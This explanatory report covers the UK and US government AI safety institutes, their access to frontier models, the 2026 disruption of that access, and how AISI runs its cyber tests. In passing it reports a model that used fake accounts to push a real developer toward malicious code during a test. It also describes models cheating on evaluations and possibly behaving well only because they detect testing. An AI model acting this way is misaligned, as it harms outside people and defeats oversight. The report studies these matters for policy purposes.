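# Government AI safety institutes as intermediaries between AI developers and policymakers

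## What the institutes are and why governments rely on them

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and explain the results to officials. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The US center has been renamed twice; CAISI is the abbreviation of its second name. Both date from November 2023. Other countries later founded their own, and an international network has linked the institutes since November 2024.

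Governments want these institutes because the companies that build AI know far more about it than ministers do. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. They hold the models, the training records and the results of their own tests, and they employ a large share of the people who could interpret them. When a developer tells a minister that a new model can find flaws in banking software, or that its filters will stop a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen, the minister has no way to check. The developer may be honest, but it is describing its own product, and it has to satisfy investors who hope the product is powerful as well as officials who worry that it is.

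*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister in September 2026, describes a summer of incidents in which AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools) went beyond what their operators intended. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as the organizations that reported such incidents. AISI is the only one of the three that is part of the government, and without it the minister could have told Parliament only what the two companies had chosen to disclose.

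### Two institutes from one summit

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the UK government announced a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind such products, with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and by September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Much of its early work was recruitment, because hardly anyone in the civil service had experience building these models.

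On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and used the occasion to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. In its foreword Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State, quoted Alan Turing's remark that "we can only see a short distance ahead". The institute's stated aim was to minimize surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

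The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute during the same summit and put it at NIST. That choice did much to shape the institute, because NIST writes measurement methods and voluntary guidelines and does not regulate. The institute has stayed there. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans in June 2025 to remake it as a new center, NIST (2025) said the center would continue to operate within the agency.

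Both institutes have changed names as political priorities shifted. Britain announced its institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

| Country | Name | In use |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | 2023, until November |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 |
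| UK | AI Security Institute (AISI) | since February 2025 |
| US | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | since autumn 2026 |

### Staff, money and powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is much the larger of the two. In mid-2026 it put its funding at £66 million per financial year and its technical staff at more than 100, in addition to policy and operations staff. It also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, nearly two years' worth of its earlier budget. DSIT, its parent department at the time, said in the annual report for 2025 to 2026 that AISI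 had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up that parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and shared out its functions. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

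Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that this is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which is consistent with the £66 million figure at current exchange rates. The story describes the center as "tiny" and lacking a permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

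Neither body is a regulator. They do not issue licenses and cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model for testing and relies on developers' goodwill. In October 2025, a question in the House of Lords invited the government to turn AISI's advisory role into binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government by describing the institute's research and saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. A year later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, still listed statutory powers for model access, independent verification of developers' safety claims, and a power to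 stop among the gaps in UK policy.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the American mandate, using "super intelligence", or SI, to mean what is generally called AI. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its priorities include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and works with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. The mandate lists no power to license or block a model.

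The center does not yet have its own law, either. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the center in law and give it $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the job required. The bill is still at an early stage in Congress. Until one passes, the executive branch can rename, move or shrink CAISI largely as it likes, and a British prime minister has much the same freedom with AISI.

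The ABC News story makes a useful comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets standards that manufacturers have to meet. The AI institutes also run safety tests, but they can't set binding standards. They also have more trouble getting access to what they test, because the most useful time to test a model is before it goes on sale.

### The vocabulary of testing

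A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it usually loses that status within a year. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to prevent misuse. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, or use a separate program to scan conversations and cut them off.

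An evaluation can measure what a model is able to do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers measuring ability often want the safeguards switched off, since a refusal would hide what the model can do, while those testing the safeguards leave them on and attack them. A model with alarming abilities can still be reasonably safe to offer to the public, provided its safeguards hold. An official who hears only one of the two results could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

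Some evaluations use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which testers see whether a model can carry out an attack. Others are uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. These studies come closer than exam scores to measuring what security officials want to know. CAISI has drafted guidance on uplift studies, and NIST is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

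Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. For most frontier models, this requires the developer's cooperation. Once an open-weight model is released, an institute can test it without anyone's permission, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. But users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it if a test reveals something dangerous.

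### Intermediaries between science and policy

Scholars of science policy were studying bodies of this type long before AI safety institutes existed. The political scientist David Guston's *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001) described organizations that sit between research and politics and have obligations to both. Such a body produces things both sides can use, such as a shared standard or an assessment. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them, and it answers separately to each side. Guston thought this separate accountability kept the arrangement stable, because a body that leaned too far toward one side would lose the other's support. A well-known example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies the harm done by air pollution and gets its core funding from both the US environmental regulator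 and the motor industry.

AISI fits the description fairly well. As of mid-2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser and had previously led a team at OpenAI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The fit is imperfect because Guston's two sides are science and politics, while AI involves a third party, the developer, which owns the thing under study. Researchers studying acid rain could collect samples themselves, but AISI relies on developers to share unreleased models. It formally answers to ministers but could offer them much less without that access, so in practice it has to keep both ministers and developers satisfied.

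Research on environmental advice may explain why people listen to an AI safety institute. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues looked at cases in which scientific advice did or did not lead to action, and concluded that advice works when the people concerned see it as credible, salient and legitimate.

Credibility means technical soundness. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated network, and the model instead finds the answer in a file that someone left on the test machine. Its score goes up, but the test provides no evidence that it can break into such networks. The problem is current enough that CAISI staff have published a post about it, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, on the center's research blog.

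Salience is relevance to the decision at hand. A table of benchmark scores may be flawless and still not help a minister decide what to do. The AI Security Institute features a more salient result on its website. On cyber tasks, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An official responsible for hospital networks can use this gap as a rough estimate of how long a new hacking ability stays behind a developer's safeguards before a comparable one becomes free to download.

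Legitimacy is whether people see the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of those who disagree. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that findings might be softened to suit the technology industry. Even if the tests were as good as before, outsiders would have a new reason to discount them.

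Cash and colleagues also found that strengthening one of the three qualities can weaken the others, and the institutes face this tradeoff. Hiring from the AI companies brings in people who know how to test a model, but it also raises suspicion that they will go easy on former colleagues. Moving closer to political power involves a similar tradeoff. Some people told the Associated Press that proximity to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, and AISI's move to the Cabinet Office could plausibly offer the same benefits. Salience may well rise in both cases, but whether the institutes keep their legitimacy probably depends on how visibly their scientists control their own findings.

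In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes advisers by their role. An issue advocate argues for a particular course. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An honest broker lays out the range of policy options and what each would involve, and leaves the choice to others. In these terms, AISI's public work is mostly that of a science arbiter, because it reports what models can do and seldom sets out policy options. People often call it an honest broker, but they mean a trustworthy go-between. CAISI's mandate combines the roles of arbiter and advocate, since the center is charged with both measuring models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

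### From access to decision

Technical evidence has to go through several steps to reach policy: access to a model, a test, a finding, a report and a decision. For example, in the same September 2026 statement, Narayan told Parliament that, according to AISI's testing, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

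AISI first needed access to the models so it could run them. It then tested them on cyber tasks of different lengths and recorded their successes and failures. Arriving at its finding, the doubling time, took judgment, because AISI had to decide how often a model must succeed to count as reliable and fit a trend through models released months apart. It published its report of the result in May. An institute may also report privately to officials or the developer, and the private version can contain details that would help an attacker if they were public.

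It is hardest to show that an institute's evidence changed a decision. When a minister quotes a figure to Parliament, the minister or an adviser has clearly read it, but the government may not have done anything differently as a result. Companies also make some of the relevant decisions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with companies as support for their "safety-related decisions". A developer that fixes a weakness before release because AISI found it has acted on evidence from a public body, even though no official made a decision.

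## How the institutes get access to AI models

What an institute can conclude about a model depends on which version its testers had, how long they had it and how much of it they could see. A developer can offer anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to demand any of this access.

### Degrees of access

The simplest form of access is the public product. An institute can open an account, or pay to send questions through the developer's programming interface (API), and test what any customer can. This shows how the product behaves on a given day, including whether an ordinary user can get it to answer questions it should refuse. It is a poor way to measure the model's abilities because the safeguards are still on, and the testing can't start until the public has the model.

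Testers who get an early version of a model can find flaws while the developer still has time to fix them. But developers often keep training a model or adjusting its filters until shortly before release, so early results, especially those about safeguards, may not hold for the released version. Testers are also limited by the time available. A team with a few days can run tests it has already prepared, but finding a new way around a filter may take weeks. If testers find no weakness in three days, that is little evidence that determined criminals will find none in a year.

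Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can test their abilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI had similar access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. In a test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had a live internet connection, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were disabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

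If the safeguards had been on, the model might have refused the exercise, and AISI would not have seen any of this. The result is much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do with one of Anthropic's general-release models, which have the filters that AISI's version lacked.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, but developers usually show customers only a summary. Testers who can read the full reasoning can check whether a model solved a problem or found the answer in a stray file, and whether it noticed that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, and AISI and Anthropic have publicly disagreed about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change. Improved training would be reassuring, but a model that behaves well because it recognizes an evaluation might behave differently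 in actual use. Testers who saw only the model's actions would have little evidence for deciding between these explanations. Even the full reasoning leaves some doubt, because what a model writes does not always match what drives its behavior.

Internal documents let a tester check the developer's claims about its model. Training records can show that the model had already seen the questions in a test, in which case a high score may only reflect memory. The developer's own test results can show failures that it left out of its public report. But the developer chooses which documents to hand over, unless someone has the power to demand the rest.

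Access to a model's weights allows the most thorough testing. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that testers who can only send questions and read answers will miss problems that testers with the weights could find. A tester with the weights can examine the model's internal activity, search for attacks mathematically instead of by trial and error, and retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. These methods are the best available tests of what a foreign intelligence service could do with a stolen model.

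Sharing model weights with an institute also creates a security risk, because each additional copy must be protected. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). This risk doesn't apply to open-weight models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026, because their weights are already public.

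CAISI is looking for a way to test closed models without either side revealing confidential material. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data held by someone else. OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets a researcher send code to the machine that holds the sensitive material and receive only the results. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous measurement even when the model, the data or the test itself must stay confidential. A developer could keep its weights private, and a government could test the model on questions about nerve agents without showing them to the developer. So far this is a research project, and NIST's announcement names no frontier developer as a participant.

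### The American agreements

The US institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each is a memorandum of understanding that sets up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that such memoranda are not legally binding.

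OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the deal on partly patriotic grounds. "We think it's important that this happens at the national level," he wrote in a post quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, adding that the US needed to continue to lead. The remark looks more significant now, given what happened to British access two years later.

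On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased. The newer agreements provide for testing before and after release, including in classified environments, and let evaluators from other parts of government take part. CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

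NIST announced the arrangements in press releases that omit most of the details needed to judge them. Access "prior to" release could mean the day before or three months before. Neither announcement sets a minimum testing period or specifies which version of a model a developer must supply or what happens if it delivers late. The 2026 announcement mentions information-sharing and a group of experts from several agencies, but gives no rule for who may see a result. Neither announcement covers publication, so an outsider can't tell whether CAISI may publish an unfavorable finding over a developer's objection, or whether the developer sees a draft first. The terms were also renegotiated, but the changes are not public.

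Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department had removed its version of the press release from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that the old link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's website, which had general information about the program but no specifics of the new arrangement. NIST's copy of the announcement is still available.

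A developer can also choose not to sign a testing agreement. Meta had none as of late June 2026, and the White House was publicly pressing it to submit its models, according to Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. On 3 August the White House said it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would begin, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

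### The British arrangements

The UK institute was slow to get access to models. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers and several governments agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Nearly six months later, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported that most leading developers were still not giving the institute early access, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. One industry complaint was that companies could not go through a separate process in every country.

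Access improved soon afterwards. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute before release, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Early access became so routine that Anthropic made headlines when it left AISI out in September 2026.

The government has since signed broad memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). Unlike the American agreements, these have been published in full. Much of their content covers other subjects, such as using AI in public services. On security, the companies agree to keep working with AISI, and OpenAI agrees to share more technical information. Google DeepMind also agreed to do joint safety research with AISI, for which it shares access to its models. The memoranda are voluntary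 statements of intent, so AISI cannot rely on them to obtain a particular model by a particular date or to settle a dispute about what it may publish.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

British access to American models already looked less secure by the summer of 2026. In June the US government temporarily restricted exports of two related Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The Commerce Department had raised concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions, but in July *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

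On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved partners only. AISI did not receive it before release. Jones (2026), following up a Financial Times report, writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's announcement said that only "a set of US organisations" had access and that the company was working with the US government to extend it to others in the US and abroad, so AISI was one of many foreign organisations without the model. In the same week AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI released on 3 September and rated at its "critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

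Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI followed on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes Politico's story. A senior administration official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

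The reason is partly plausible. If a new model can find flaws in American government networks, officials would want to fix those flaws before more people have the model. It is less clear why testing by a close ally should wait for those repairs. AISI's testers are looking for dangers in the same models, and a delay could leave less time to fix what they find.

Stan reports that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI to Bloomberg, and that the White House replied to neither outlet. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. For OpenAI, the public evidence goes no further than AISI's test of Astra and does not establish whether the company withheld Sol and Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had declined to submit within a month. That count relies on Politico's report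 of a request, which neither company had confirmed when the article appeared.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and that AISI would again have early access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic and AISI were visibly cooperating again by 23 October, when they published companion reports on the Mythos 5 incident.

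Only part of this account is on the record. Anthropic announced that it had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organizations, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. The evidence for the White House request comes from unnamed people. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes Politico's report to one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Because an official in each government backed the story, the request very likely happened. The account of the reversal, and of Narayan's part in it, comes from the Telegraph.

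The link between the request and Mythos 5.1 is even weaker. Butcher writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, but Anthropic launched it on September 1. An earlier request could explain this, as could the standing policy the senior official mentioned. But a standing policy would be hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra that same week, unless the US had finished its own review first. Nobody has published the date of the request, so the order of events is uncertain.

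For the same reason, it is unclear how long the interruption lasted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1 because AISI had been without that model since its launch.

### Does dependence soften the findings?

If a developer can refuse an institute access, the institute has a reason to be agreeable. To get access to the next model, it might soften its wording, hold a report until after the launch, or focus on topics the developer finds comfortable. It could do this without falsifying anything, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

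AISI's handling of Mythos 5 is the best evidence that the institute has not softened its public findings to please developers, at least in the most visible cases. On 4 August 2026 it published a report on the model's behavior that was plainly unwelcome for Anthropic. The report was also awkward for AISI, which had deliberately switched on the internet access that let the model reach real people, a standard practice it has since dropped. In October, AISI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about why newer models behaved better instead of settling on a joint explanation. An institute anxious to please Anthropic would probably have handled both occasions differently.

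Four weeks after AISI's August report, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement. No public evidence connects the two events, and the June export restrictions and Anthropic's coordination with Washington offer a more ordinary explanation. Still, AISI staff almost certainly noticed the timing, and under a voluntary system they cannot be sure that the next unwelcome report will have no consequences.

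The American evidence is harder to interpret. Of the evaluations on NIST's December 2026 list of notices from CAISI, four concern Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI can test without permission, and the others are joint exercises with AISI. Yet CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. It may be keeping quiet about American developers to keep their cooperation. It may equally be following its mandate, which includes assessing foreign models, or protecting security-sensitive details. Published findings alone cannot settle the question, because institutes that softened their findings would do so mostly by leaving things out.

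Defenders of voluntary agreements reply that these bring faster and deeper cooperation than a law would, and they have some good evidence. Developers have given testers unreleased models and switched off safeguards for them, which they probably would not have volunteered to do under threat of a fine. Developers have also fixed flaws after joint testing by CAISI and AISI (NIST, 2025). The parties can revise a memorandum as quickly as the technology changes, while Parliament and Congress may need years to amend a statute. A developer that resents a legally required inspection can also comply with the letter of the law while its engineers answer questions slowly and narrowly.

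The argument is persuasive about the depth of access but much weaker on its reliability, as the autumn episode showed. If Politico's account is right, AISI's access came under threat because a foreign government objected, regardless of what the companies wanted. Years of good relations with a developer offer limited protection against such an objection.

The White House has encouraged a private alternative. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes this as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by December, developers had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Auditors who work inside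 a company might see more than a government tester does. But if the companies choose and pay them, the auditors will have at least as much reason to be agreeable as AISI has, and a minister will again rely on evidence the developer commissioned.

### Legal powers to demand access

The European Union can legally compel developers to provide access. Its AI Act, a 2024 law, lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models. The Office can do so when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it is complying with the law, or to investigate "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations poses such a risk. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a developer that refuses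 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

AISI has no comparable power, but the AI Office's power has limits. The Office must consult a board of member states before an evaluation, and the Commission's request must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. More importantly, the Act does not generally apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The AI Office can therefore demand access to a product that Europeans are already using, while AISI, when its relations with developers are good, gets access to the model earlier and with its safeguards off. The Act also might not have covered Mythos 5.1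 in September, since Anthropic was supplying it only to American organizations.

The British government has been promising a law of its own since July 2024, when it included requirements for developers of the most powerful models in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans. That November Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, said the law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding, but it has not appeared. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given the day after the Telegraph reported the return of access, Narayan (2026) promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves it free to decide that a law on access to models is unnecessary. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would go much further and ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but such bills rarely become law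 without government support.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that only legislation would end AISI's reliance on developers' goodwill, but they focus on making the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to support British firms that test AI and to work on neglected research problems, such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. This would give AISI useful work if developers denied it access again. It would not replace early testing, because ministers who want to know what a model can do before its release need advice from someone who has tried it.

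Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one of the more ambitious proposals in the United States in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a company could follow a model through training and read documents that a visiting team would not know to request. They could also come to think like the company's staff, so they would need an employer and a career outside it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The worry is that large companies write rules that only they can afford to follow. This concern is fair if small developers face costly obligations, but less so if the law covers only the few companies that train frontier models,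 including Anthropic.

Another argument for compulsory evidence does not depend on trusting or distrusting any particular company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that faith in institutions is no substitute for verifiable evidence when AI shapes so much of the economy. The paper also discusses Executive Order 14409, the order behind a 30-day federal review.

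A law that gave institutes only a general right to test models might get them no more than a customer account. A useful law would specify which version an institute can test and for how many days at minimum. It would also give the institute a copy with reduced safeguards and the right to publish its findings after removing anything dangerous. Developers could still offer more voluntarily, so the institutes would not necessarily lose the deeper cooperation they have now. The institutes would have much less reason to please developers, because a developer could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by withholding its next model.

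Even a well-drafted British law would not guarantee AISI access to every model. Parliament can set conditions for companies that sell AI in the UK, but the leading developers are mostly American, and those conditions may not cover models they have not yet offered to British customers. If the US government forbade a company to share a model and British law required it, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. It would very probably stay out, because the British market is smaller than the American one. A British law could help AISI get models from a reluctant developer, but if the US government objected, AISI would still need an agreement between the two governments.

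## How a test becomes a finding

To turn access to a model into a finding that an official can use, testers choose a question about a risk, build a task that bears on it, and help the model do as well as it can over several runs. They then compare the result with what people can do, estimate its uncertainty, let the developer comment, and publish. In December 2026 AISI published a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The test illustrates this procedure, including the parts that headlines tend to leave out.

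### Choosing the question

Testers do better to write down the question before they see any results, because afterwards they can easily pick a threshold that suits them. Some questions come from developers' own safety policies. OpenAI, for example, says a model has reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems (ones deliberately configured to resist attack) without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

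AISI's question was close to the second part of that definition. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), asks whether a model can find its own way into a company network that has passed a security review and has no planted weakness. A minister probably wants to know something broader, such as whether criminals will soon be able to shut down a hospital. No single test answers that, so someone has to infer the broader answer from the narrow one.

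AISI has been measuring AI models' cyber abilities since 2023 and has had to keep replacing its tests. It started with questions in a chat window and moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

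Each exercise tests one skill, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover. The designers deliberately left a weak route through the network, which makes scoring easy because testers know a solution exists and can measure how far the model got. But the test can't show whether a model would get into a network where nobody had left such a route.

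### Building Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the firm also worked on AISI's earlier ranges and sells similar ones to other organizations that test AI.

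*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest public summary of the technical details. The network has separate Windows systems for the company's general business, its administrators and its researchers. Administrators have to work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the computers looks for malicious activity. The model starts on a machine with standard hacking tools and can reach the network, but has no login for it.

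The goal is to recover a hash, or scrambled form, of the chief administrator's password for the research systems. On Windows, an attacker can often use a hash in place of the password, so whoever holds this one effectively controls those systems. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the correct hash or does not. AISI gave the models this objective and no further guidance.

### Getting the model's best performance

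Testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model, and a half-hearted attempt gives a falsely reassuring score. So they switch off the safeguards, supply suitable tools, adjust the instructions and allow plenty of time. This is usually called elicitation.

A test's result depends heavily on how much text the model is allowed to read and write. Developers measure this in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word. In the April test, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens.

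When a model fails a test, officials learn only what it could do within the test's budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy, but AISI acknowledged that the model might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

A failed test can also mislead officials about which ability a model lacks. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built to test attacks on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the test provided very little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. An official would have had little basis to conclude that factories and power stations were safe from it for the time being. A month later, a newer version solved the whole range in three of ten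 attempts.

### Inspect

Testers need software to give a model its task, connect it to tools, record what it does and score the outcome. AISI wrote its own, called Inspect, and made it open source in May 2024.

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset holds the problems, a "solver" defines how the model attempts them (for example, whether it can run code and try again after an error), and a "scorer" checks whether it succeeded. Inspect can run a model's commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from other systems. It also logs every message and tool call. Another team can run the same evaluation on a different model by changing one line, and get reasonably comparable results.

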